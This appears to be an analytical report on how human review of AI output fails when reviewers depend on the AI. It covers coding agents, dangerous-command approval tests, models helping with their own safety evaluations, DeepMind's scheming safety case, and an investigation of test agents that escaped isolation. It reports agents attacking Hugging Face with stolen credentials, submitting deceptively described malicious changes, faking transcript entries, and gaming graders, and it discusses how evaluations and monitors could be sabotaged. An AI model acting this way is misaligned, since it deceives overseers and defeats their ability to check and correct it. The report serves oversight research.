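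To measure directly how well engineers catch defects, a company needs changes it knows are defective. It could seed errors or have engineers carefully re-examine a random sample of merged code. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the model's own flaws by their miss rate on flaws seeded independently of the model. If an engineer misses 60% of the model's flaws and 40% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 1.5, so the engineer is worse at catching this model's mistakes than at catching mistakes in general. Neither miss rate can be calculated from the data in He et al.

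### Approving an agent's actions as it works

A coding agent can do damage before anyone reviews its code, for example by deleting files. Many agents therefore ask the user for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a figure of 93% and attributes users' reduced attention to "approval fatigue".

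Even an attentive user may have little to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the file contains, and the request does not show that code. The same paper analysed 290 reports of damage by agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

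#### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The vendor changed only the text on screen, so approving the command did no harm. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which a classifier decides whether to allow an action instead of asking the user.

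Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where tester and classifier disagreed. The other two cells follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Of the 116 that the classifier allowed, the testers approved 110, a conditional failure probability of 95%. Their overall failure rate was 86%, so the dependence factor is about 1.1. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of six. The testers decided without the classifier, so it is more likely that both found the same commands difficult than that the classifier influenced the testers.

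As in the 2004 mammogram experiments, the factor is a poor summary, because here it could not have exceeded 1.16. Adding the testers to the classifier would have reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through by only six, from 116 to 110.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when the changes affect important production systems.

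People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In one condition, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants blocked these 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions that the task required 94.1% of the time.

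Two differences from Anthropic's test may explain the gap. Yan described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, so participants did not have to interpret a command. More than a third of the actions also went too far, compared with one planted command per session in Anthropic's test, which gave Yan's participants more reason to keep looking. The two results are not catch rates for the same task, however, because some of Yan's participants may have been happy to let the assistant do more than they had asked.

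### What a 97% approval rate means

A high approval rate could mean that users are not paying attention, or that almost everything the agent asks to do is harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user refuses nine of the dangerous requests and 291 harmless ones that they don't want. A careless user refuses one dangerous request and 299 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless user approves nine dangerous actions and the careful user only one.

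The figure also leaves out actions that never produce a request. Anthropic reports that about half of active users have written rules that automatically allow some commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. If users exempt mainly routine commands, the remaining requests should be riskier than average, which would make a 97% approval rate more worrying. But many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command, so users may also have exempted some dangerous ones.

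Some users may supervise the agent in other ways. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than commands because a plan explains what the agent intends to do, or plans may need correcting more often.

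*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, the average approval rate understates the care they take over the requests that matter most. Self-reports are weak evidence of this, though, because people may not notice when they approve a request without checking it.

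Placing dangerous requests in real users' sessions would distinguish between the two explanations better than any survey. A company could also have people with access to the full context label a random sample of requests as harmful or harmless, then compare how often users approved each kind. Recording how long users looked at each request would help too, because a user who approves a complicated command in half a second has probably not read it, even if the command was harmless.

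Anthropic's test is the closest to this kind of evidence, and it supports inattention as the explanation. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Harmless requests probably don't explain the decline, because every command in the comparison was dangerous. However, testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. Comparing early and late decisions by the same people would rule that out.

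Anthropic's data from real sessions are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and if it shares blind spots with the auto mode classifier, as different models often do, it would miss some of the harmful actions that the classifier wrongly allowed. That would make auto mode look safer than it is. Users of the two modes may also have been doing different kinds of work.

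### Whether a reviewer's independence wears away

Ghanem argues that human reviewers start with an advantage because they learned to program differently from a model, so they should tend to miss different flaws. But this independence "erodes with exposure" to the model. A reviewer who reads the model's explanation first may adopt its assumptions and stop considering other ways the code could fail. A reviewer who works for months with a model that is usually right may also check less carefully, and eventually lose the skill to find flaws unaided.

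The evidence for this is indirect. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. This suggests that the assistant's assumptions influenced them, but they were writing code, not reviewing it. Ghanem also cites work on vigilance by Parasuraman and Manzey, but it concerns other kinds of automation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* itself reports no new experiment and presents the claim as a hypothesis.

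Ghanem proposes comparing reviewers who see the machine's verdict before recording their own with reviewers who see it afterwards. If the order made no difference, he would consider the hypothesis refuted. This would be a good test of influence within a single review, but it would not show whether reviewers' independence declines over months. To test that, researchers would need to follow the same engineers and measure the ratio of their two miss rates at intervals.

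Engineers can also become less attentive without becoming less independent of the model. An engineer who grows tired may miss 80% of both the model's flaws and seeded ones, up from 40% of each. The engineer is then a much weaker safeguard, but Ghanem's ratio is still 1. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test and the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company could both be due to lost attention, and neither shows that people have begun to share the model's blind spots.

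Human review can also succeed when it matters. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and a human reviewer caught it.

### When the reviewing model trusts another tool

The second model in a code review may depend on another tool. Companies often give it the results of static analysis, in which an ordinary program checks code for defects without running it. Ghanem considers such programs a good source of independent evidence about the types of flaw they cover, because they do not share a language model's assumptions. The approver gains little from that independence if a model reads the results first and accepts their mistakes.

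In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models use analysis notes when looking for vulnerabilities in code. They had models from four vendors examine 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each pair consisting of a vulnerable version and its repaired version. With each function, the model received no notes, true notes or false notes. Some false notes listed a missing safety check as present in the vulnerable version, and others listed the check as missing from the repaired version.

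The false assurances reduced the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The models often looked for and found a check that a note described as missing, but they were much less likely to dispute a note that a check was present. Radiologists reading after an AI similarly rejected its false marks more easily than they found the cancers it had missed.

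In the invoice example, an analyser might wrongly report that the code checks who owns each invoice. The second model accepts this and writes a clean review. The engineer sees that neither tool found a problem and approves the change, so one error has weakened all three checks. Suppose the model would have caught 60 of 100 such flaws but catches only 41 because of the false report. The engineer then has to find 59 flaws instead of 40, and each comes with a reassuring review.

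Liu and Gao partly corrected the problem by having the model verify each of the analyser's claims in a separate step and then showing it the claims that failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points in cases with false assurances. The gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

Liu and Gao invented the false notes, so their results show how models respond to an analyser's mistakes but not how often real analysers make them. The models also judged each function in isolation, and no engineer checked their work. A company would still have to measure how often an analyser's false assurance gets past both the model and the engineer.

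## Safety evaluations read with the help of the models being assessed

AI developers also use coding agents to work on the software that tests new models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A bug in this software can make a dangerous model look safe to everyone who relies on the result, and the model that introduced the bug may be the one being tested.

### How a developer decides to release a model

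A developer gives a new model tasks that would reveal a danger, such as breaking into a computer system, and keeps a transcript of what it wrote and did. There are usually too many transcripts for people to read, so other models grade them and pick some for staff to examine. The staff write a report, and someone senior decides whether the company can release the model and with what protections.

Anthropic describes its version of this process in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a long report it published with the model in February 2026. Specialist teams tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and autonomous research, and summarised their findings. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decided which protections the model needed.

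The testers, the critics and the two people who decide may all depend on the same test scores, so they may not be three separate human safeguards. Suppose a developer will add protections if a model solves more than half of 200 hacking tasks. The model solves 120, or 60%, but a repair to the scoring program makes it reject 30 correct answers in an unusual format, so the reported score is 45%. The critics could question whether the tasks were hard enough, and the chief executive could ask for a wider safety margin, but neither would discover the 30 rejected answers from the report.

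Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model, saved at different points in training, and uses the highest score. This is a sensible precaution against one snapshot doing badly by chance, but it would not help with the faulty scoring program, a common-cause failure that would lower every snapshot's score.

### Opus 4.6 and its own evaluation infrastructure

Anthropic says in the card that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models". Its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding agent Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could use such access to influence how its capabilities are measured.

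Anthropic thinks the risk was not significant this time because it believes that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is partly circular, because if Opus 4.6 had distorted the evaluations, Anthropic might have found no evidence against it. But Anthropic also reviewed training data, examined the model's internal workings, observed it in pilot use and had outside testers assess it. Altering a scoring program would not by itself have altered all of those checks. The card's explanation does not list which parts of the infrastructure Opus 4.6 changed, so a reader can't tell how much of the evidence it could have affected.

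Finding no evidence of misaligned goals also means little unless the assessment would probably have found them if they existed. In a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment, according to a review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Tests of how well a model hides its intentions while answering questions would support this claim only in part, because a model that also repairs the test software has another way to hide them. METR based its review partly on other evidence, including its own measurement of how long a task Opus 4.6 can complete and preliminary results from unreleased tests.

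Neither of Anthropic's reasons covers an honest mistake, and a model with no hidden goals could have made the faulty repair in the example above. Anthropic does warn that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It says it is monitoring this risk and developing mitigations, but the card's explanation does not describe those mitigations.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the AI policy commentator Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". He called for independent evaluators with real authority. Outside evaluators would help most if they ran tests on their own infrastructure. If they only read Anthropic's scores, they would be in the same position as the company's internal critics.

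#### When the tests no longer settle the question

Anthropic relied mainly on people's impressions to decide an important question, whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model's scores had roughly reached the level below which Anthropic could easily have ruled this out, so the company turned to staff experience with long, complex tasks and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could do the job with the tools then available or expected soon, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools.

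Staff who have worked with a model for weeks have evidence that does not pass through the scoring program, so a bug in that program would not mislead them. But their judgement can be wrong for other reasons. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, points to earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get. Sixteen employees of the same company, using the same model for similar work, could also share blind spots.

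Anthropic's September 2026 index of how much of its research is led by AI has a different weakness, because the company's own models made the ratings. If a model overrates or underrates its contribution in the same way every month, the trend may still be informative, but the level could be wrong. Switching to a new rating model could also change the trend. Anthropic could check for both problems by having the researchers who did the work rate a random sample before seeing the model's ratings.

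### Graders from the same family

A developer can avoid having a model grade itself by using an earlier model as the grader. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the developer may have trained both models on much of the same data and with similar methods. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 drew criticism because most of the evaluators were Claude models.

Opus 4.7, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4.8, summarised transcripts from the new model's training so that Anthropic could look for worrying behaviour. It also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. In about 2,600 automated audit sessions, Claude models both probed Opus 4.8 and judged its responses. These models included Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without the usual safety training.

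Anthropic acknowledged that some judgements might inherit Opus 4.7's biases. It tested for one such bias by checking whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, and took the result as evidence that favouritism had little effect. This test is useful, but it does not detect errors that the judge shares with the model being assessed. Suppose Opus 4.8 gets around a blocked network connection to finish a task, and Opus 4.7 scores this as good problem-solving. Opus 4.7 would give the same score whatever the label, so Anthropic would find no favouritism even though the score was wrong. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves.

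The criticism does not show that the scores were wrong, and a related model can still be a useful critic. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the card and access to internal discussions of it, and Mythos Preview identified the lack of an evaluation for whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, an outside testing company, also ran evaluations, including some similar to Anthropic's on a smaller set of scenarios. However, if Anthropic and the outside testers both used Claude models as judges, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears, even though they are separate organisations.

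Some dangers may not appear in the transcript at all, and replacing the grader would not reveal them, even if the replacement were a human with unlimited time. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity instead of its text, it estimated that about 0.5% of sampled episodes involved an awareness of grading that the model might exploit. The figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes cases that Anthropic considered benign.

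### The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Anthropic's disclosure concerns the tests, but a developer may also rely on people to stop a model that the tests have misjudged. Google DeepMind did so in a safety case it published in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

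DeepMind reasoned that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. A scheming model under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as the best humans, and would also need to understand its own situation. DeepMind presented tests suggesting that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both abilities. The argument holds only if human oversight works about as well on a model as on an employee.

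Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they set out a counter-case, an argument that the safety case has not established its conclusion. They objected that DeepMind had not specified who reviews the model's work, what those people can block, how quickly they can step in or how they would shut the model down. They also argued that a model can produce more work than people can properly review, and that many copies of the model can make the same mistake at once.

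The reviewers also mentioned automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure, but their most specific evidence came from DeepMind's own tests. In one test, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. This is direct evidence of influence, but not a failure rate for DeepMind's staff. The reviewers warn that the results could reflect time pressure on users or weak oversight in the experiment, as well as the model's stealth.

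They also worried that the oversight could weaken over time. If a model helps write the monitors, tests and logging systems that will oversee later models, its mistakes can become part of the safeguards. The reviewers call this a circular dependence. In a second counter-case, a model with access to the company's software might be able to sabotage an evaluation program, because the program is itself code. Anthropic has given Opus 4.6 this kind of access, although nobody has shown that the model misused it.

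#### How strong the counter-case is

The reviewers cite two accidents, caused by people who were not hiding anything, to show that ordinary oversight can fail. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after deploying faulty code. A single change caused the damage in both cases, so a scheming model might not need to stay hidden for long.

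The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Neither example shows how often a human reviewer would catch a harmful change. DeepMind could reasonably reply that it checks important changes more carefully than those companies did, but it would then have to describe those checks.

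The reviewers asked developers for that kind of evidence, including descriptions of the people and tools involved in oversight, logs of representative runs, the monitors' outputs, and examples of failures and near misses. They also asked for proof that the controls operated in the setting the safety case covers. For the tests, they wanted the full design, the reasons for each threshold, and an explanation of how the developer ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly.

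DeepMind had limited involvement in the review. It clarified its main claim before the work began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. It had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses in its own paper, including the possibility that people would oversee AI less strictly than they oversee employees. Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as exploratory research.

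The counter-case shows that DeepMind had not established how well human oversight works, but its authors do not claim to show that severe harm will occur. To go further, they would need the conditional failure probability for DeepMind's staff. Their list of requested evidence does not name this probability, though records of near misses would help to estimate it.

### How investigators read the Hugging Face transcripts

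In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why.

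METR reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the evidence. These agents often directed large groups of further agents. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

| Material | Amount | How people and models read it |
|---|---|---|
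| Messages and files from the board | More than 70,000 | Models sorted them, and people inspected selected entries |
| Transcripts of individual agents | About 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long | Models searched them, and people inspected selected passages |
| The models' written analysis | More than 1,000 pages | People spot-checked it |

The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. This gave them some information that Sol had not selected, though those researchers were still working out what had happened.

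Sol was an awkward choice of reader because it had taken part in the attack. The investigators attributed about 5% of the participating agents to Sol and the rest to an unreleased research model. In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) had also detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. That is a reason to check Sol's reports carefully, although a model that cheats on a test will not necessarily misreport what other agents did.

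#### What the checks found

To check the records, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also compared their reconstructed times with 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI. These checks are good evidence that little was missing from the records, but they don't show how well Sol understood them.

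When the investigators checked Sol's analysis, they found serious errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had faked entries in their own records found 96, about 7% of the transcripts, but missed several others, including the agent that had started the message board.

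The investigators knew that the search had missed cases but not how many. If they had independently found 20 transcripts with faked entries and the search had caught 15 of them, they could have estimated that it missed a quarter and that the true number was about 128 rather than 96. That estimate would still be too low if the faked entries that people found were also the easiest for Sol to find.

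The results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. A search with a narrow definition found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches, with looser criteria that included some other kinds of cheating, put the share at around 50%. A human reader would also have to decide what counts as tampering, but would be more likely to notice borderline cases and ask how to classify them.

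A second reading by the same model may not help, as one error shows. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that summarised this episode did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another agent to review the summary, which suggested the first agent might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. It reasoned that the other agents on the board had approved the change, and that the attacking agent might have thought the project's owner had too.

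METR found no evidence that either Sol agent was lying, but it reports that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make that agent's reasoning seem more innocent. If the investigators had counted the two Sol agents as independent reviewers, the second would have increased their confidence in a misleading account. They avoided this because people looked at the episode themselves.

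People could not have caught every problem by reading more, because some agents learned to run one command while the transcript recorded another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST". All the faked entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. If an agent had faked a plausible result, a human reader and Sol would have seen the same false record.

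### Whether the alternative is no review

The investigators defend their use of Sol by saying that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The length of the transcripts supports this claim. A transcript of one million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged that length, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Many were longer, and understanding them would take additional time.

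The defence is weaker for the message board. About 63,000 of the entries were messages rather than files. At 30 seconds each, they would take 525 hours to read, or about a week for 13 people. Many messages would have been hard to follow without the surrounding transcripts, and reading them all might not have been the best use of the reviewers' time. But a larger team could have read a substantial random sample without AI help and used it to check how Sol had classified those messages. OpenAI also chose the time limit. It originally allowed two days, and the investigators say their two further visits substantially deepened their understanding.

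Reading a sample without AI help would not replace Sol's search. If only one of the 1,300 transcripts contained the key event, people who picked 20 at random would have about a 1.5% chance of including it, and reading those 20 would take them around 1,000 hours. A model can search all 1,300, and a person can then read the passage it finds. The investigators published many of the agents' own words as evidence of the attack, so readers do not have to take that evidence on trust from Sol.

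This defence supports some conclusions better than others because, as with Anthropic's misuse summaries, people can check what a model reports more easily than what it leaves out. METR therefore says that it found no subtle faking of records but cannot rule it out, and that it might not have noticed if Sol had lied.

Most release decisions depend on the developer's claim that it found nothing dangerous, such as Anthropic's claim that it found no evidence of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. A single transcript of dangerous behavior, found by a model and confirmed by a person, could justify delaying a release. But a developer that justifies a release by finding no such transcripts would also need to know how often its models and staff miss them.

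## What the cases share, and how to put the dependence into a risk estimate

None of the developers discussed so far has published that miss rate, and most of the other cases lack one too. The table compares all seven cases, and its last column concerns the conditional failure probability.

| Case | What the person sees | Main route to dependence | Can the person reach the original evidence? | Has anyone measured failure given machine failure? |
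|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crews | A missile symbol and the result of an IFF query | Common cause: the same missing signal misled computer and crew | Hardly, with one minute and no direct link to headquarters | No public figure |
| Breast X-ray readers with older software | The films, with marked areas | Shared difficulty, with some influence | Yes | Yes: 59% with the marks, 57% without |
| Doctors with newer AI | The films or case notes, with the AI's marks or advice | Influence | Yes | Yes, in small experiments: 61% with AI and 29% without in the British one |
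| Content moderators and misuse investigators | Posts that a classifier flagged, or a model's summary | Filtering | Only for what a model selected | No, but it is 100% for items that never reach a person |
| Paid raters and peer reviewers | The full item, and sometimes a chatbot's answer | Influence, often undisclosed | Yes | No, only estimates based on the errors that models share |
| Engineers | Code with tests and an AI review, or a single command | Influence for code, shared difficulty for commands | Usually for code, often not for commands | 95% for commands in Anthropic's test, nothing for code |
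| Safety evaluators | Scores, summaries and selected passages | Filtering and common-cause failure | Yes, but there is too much to read | No |

All the measured figures come from cases where someone could determine the right answer independently of the reviewer and the machine, for example by following up patients or planting dangerous commands. Most mistakes by moderators and safety evaluators stay unknown unless someone looks for them, so the lack of a figure is not evidence that dependence is low.

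A reviewer who has access to the original evidence can still depend on the AI. The readers in the British experiment could see every film and still missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed.

A risk estimate may also need different figures for the same reviewer on missed harms and on false alarms. The British readers, for example, did worse on the AI's missed cancers but better on its false alarms. False alarms are easier to study, because each one leaves a flag on record. A company that measured its reviewers on false alarms should not use the result to estimate missed attacks.

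If reviewers use AI without saying so, the analyst also has to estimate how often they do it. Suppose raters who judge for themselves miss 10% of an automated judge's errors, and raters who copy the judge's own model miss all of them. If raters copy a share u of their answers, the conditional failure probability is

0.1 × (1 − u) + u

This is about 11% if the rate is 1%, the Prolific average, and about 86% if it is 84%, the higher rate considered earlier for MTurk. A company that does not know its rate should calculate the risk at both rates.

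### Redrawing the fault tree

A fault tree that assumes independence has one failure probability for the machine and one for the person. The corrected tree needs two for the person. Let m be the share of harmful cases that the machine misses, h₁ the chance that the person fails on those cases, and h₂ the chance that the person lets through a harmful case that the machine caught. Then

P(harm gets through) = m × h₁ + (1 − m) × h₂

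Strigini and colleagues used this sequential model for X-ray readers. In the tree, each product becomes an AND gate, and an OR gate joins the two AND gates.

In the first chatbot example, h₂ was zero because a request got through only if both layers missed it. If the reviewer could also release flagged requests, and released 1% of the 9,900 harmful requests that the classifier had flagged, another 99 harmful requests would get through, more than the 55 that both layers missed.

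NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) tells analysts to write such conditions into the names of the events. In its example, which involves the rocket fuel hydrazine, the AND gate combines three events: a leak occurs, the leak is large enough to explode given that it occurs, and the leak explodes given that it is large enough. The chatbot company could name its event "reviewer allows the request, given that the classifier missed it". An analyst would then be less likely to enter the reviewer's average miss rate.

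#### A tool that several layers share

A shared tool needs its own event above the layers that depend on it. Suppose the company has built its classifier and its summarising tool on the same model. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the model misreads 50, for example as fiction. The classifier passes these, and the summaries make them look harmless. The classifier misses another 50 for reasons of its own, but their summaries are accurate. The reviewer allows 45 of the requests that the model misread and 10 of the others. The tree is then:

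- **Harmful request gets through** (OR gate): 0.55%
  - **Shared model misreads the request, and the reviewer allows it** (AND gate): 0.5% × 90% = 0.45%
  - **Only the classifier fails, and the reviewer allows the request** (AND gate): 0.5% × 20% = 0.10%
  - **Classifier flags the request, and the reviewer releases it** (AND gate): 0, if the reviewer cannot overrule a flag

The total is still 5.5 in 1,000, as in the original example, but the company can now see where the failures come from. A reviewer who never made a mistake with an accurate summary would prevent only 10 of every 55 failures, because the other 45 begin with the shared model.

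The shared event must have the same name wherever it appears in the tree. NASA warns that if one failure has two names, a calculation for an AND gate will treat it as two failures. Here an analyst might list the misreading once as a classifier fault and once as a summariser fault. The calculation would then multiply 0.5% by 0.5% and give a probability of 1 in 40,000, although the misreading happens in 1 in 200 harmful requests.

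Even a rare shared cause can dominate the estimate. NASA gives the example of three identical components that each fail 1 time in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a billion. If an assumed 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three, they fail together about 1 time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often. A company that adds AI reviewers built on the same model could similarly underestimate its risk if it multiplied their miss rates.

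#### Causes that people share

One misunderstanding can also defeat several human checks. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for nuclear plants from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. The analyst creates one event for the misunderstanding and connects it through an OR gate to each human action it could defeat, so that each action can fail by itself or because of the shared cause. The analyst must also be able to explain how the shared failure would happen. At the chatbot company, for example, the reviewer and the colleague who audits the reviewer's decisions might both misread the same vague policy.

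Thornsbury and colleagues also include a minimum probability to account for dependencies the analysis has not captured. Without one, a company could claim that four reviewers who each miss 1 case in 10 would together miss only 1 in 10,000. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method but asked for more documentation of the basis for identifying shared causes. The numerical values are for reactor crews, so an AI company would need its own.

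This analysis covers harms that get through the safeguards, so wrongful bans need a separate tree. NASA says that analysts generally leave out errors of commission, because it is hard to set limits on the wrong actions a person might take. The error of following a machine's wrong recommendation is easier to include, because the recommendation identifies the wrong action.

### A worked example from the mammography experiment

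The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which some of the suggested categories were deliberately wrong, gives both human failure rates. It does not give a realistic error rate for the AI, so this example assumes that the AI suggests the wrong category for 10% of mammograms.

| | Very experienced readers | Inexperienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wrong when the AI is right | 17.7% | 20.3% |
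| Reader wrong when the AI is wrong | 54.5% | 80.2% |
| Reader wrong overall | 21.4% | 26.3% |
| Both wrong | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| Both wrong, if independent | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Dependence factor | about 2.5 | about 3 |

For the very experienced readers, the calculation is:

Reader wrong overall = 0.9 × 17.7% + 0.1 × 54.5% = 21.4%

Both wrong = 0.1 × 54.5% = 5.5%

Both wrong, if independent = 0.1 × 21.4% = 2.1%

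An analyst who assumed independence would expect 21 wrong suggestions in every 1,000 mammograms to get past a very experienced reader, but the experiment's figures imply 55. For an inexperienced reader, the analyst would expect 26, but the figures imply 80. Very experienced readers would also choose the wrong category for about 159 of the 900 mammograms on which the AI was right, so they would be wrong on 214 in total.

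The factor changes with the assumed error rate. If the AI were wrong on only 1% of mammograms, the factor would rise to about 3.0 for very experienced readers and 3.8 for inexperienced ones, even though far fewer wrong suggestions would get through. At the experiment's error rate of 30%, it would be 1.9 and 2.1 respectively. A company should therefore record the conditional failure probability itself, because a rising factor can simply mean the AI has improved.

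#### Why the figures may not transfer

This example illustrates the method and should not be used as an estimate for a clinic. It takes failure rates from an experiment in which 30% of suggestions were wrong and applies them to an AI whose suggestions are wrong 10% of the time. Readers may behave differently when errors are rarer. Strigini and colleagues thought that a small change in a tool's miss rate would probably not affect readers, because they see too few cancers to notice it, but warned that a larger change could alter how much readers rely on the tool.

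The researchers also chose which suggestions to falsify. A real AI makes more of its mistakes on hard cases, many of which are hard for people too, so readers could do worse on its real errors than on the planted ones. The experiment also had no readings without AI, which the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and it counted harmless errors along with dangerous ones.

Taib and colleagues, who ran the British experiment, used cancers that a commercial AI system had actually missed. If an AI missed 10% of cancers, their median figures imply that about 6.1% of cancers would be missed by both the AI and a reader who saw its output, compared with 2.9% if the reader didn't see the output. But AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes this as a pilot study, which the researchers want to use to help design future ones.

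In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. An analyst should not use that figure as the probability that a reviewer fails when the AI is wrong, because a radiologist can reject wrong advice and still reach a wrong answer. Results vary so much between studies of the same task that a company would need to measure this probability for its own reviewers.

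### Measuring the conditional failure probability

Software engineers face the same problem with backup versions of a program, which tend to share faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, concluded that assessing how dependent the versions actually are is necessary but hard. To assess the dependence in human review, a company can combine several kinds of measurement.

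#### Seeded errors

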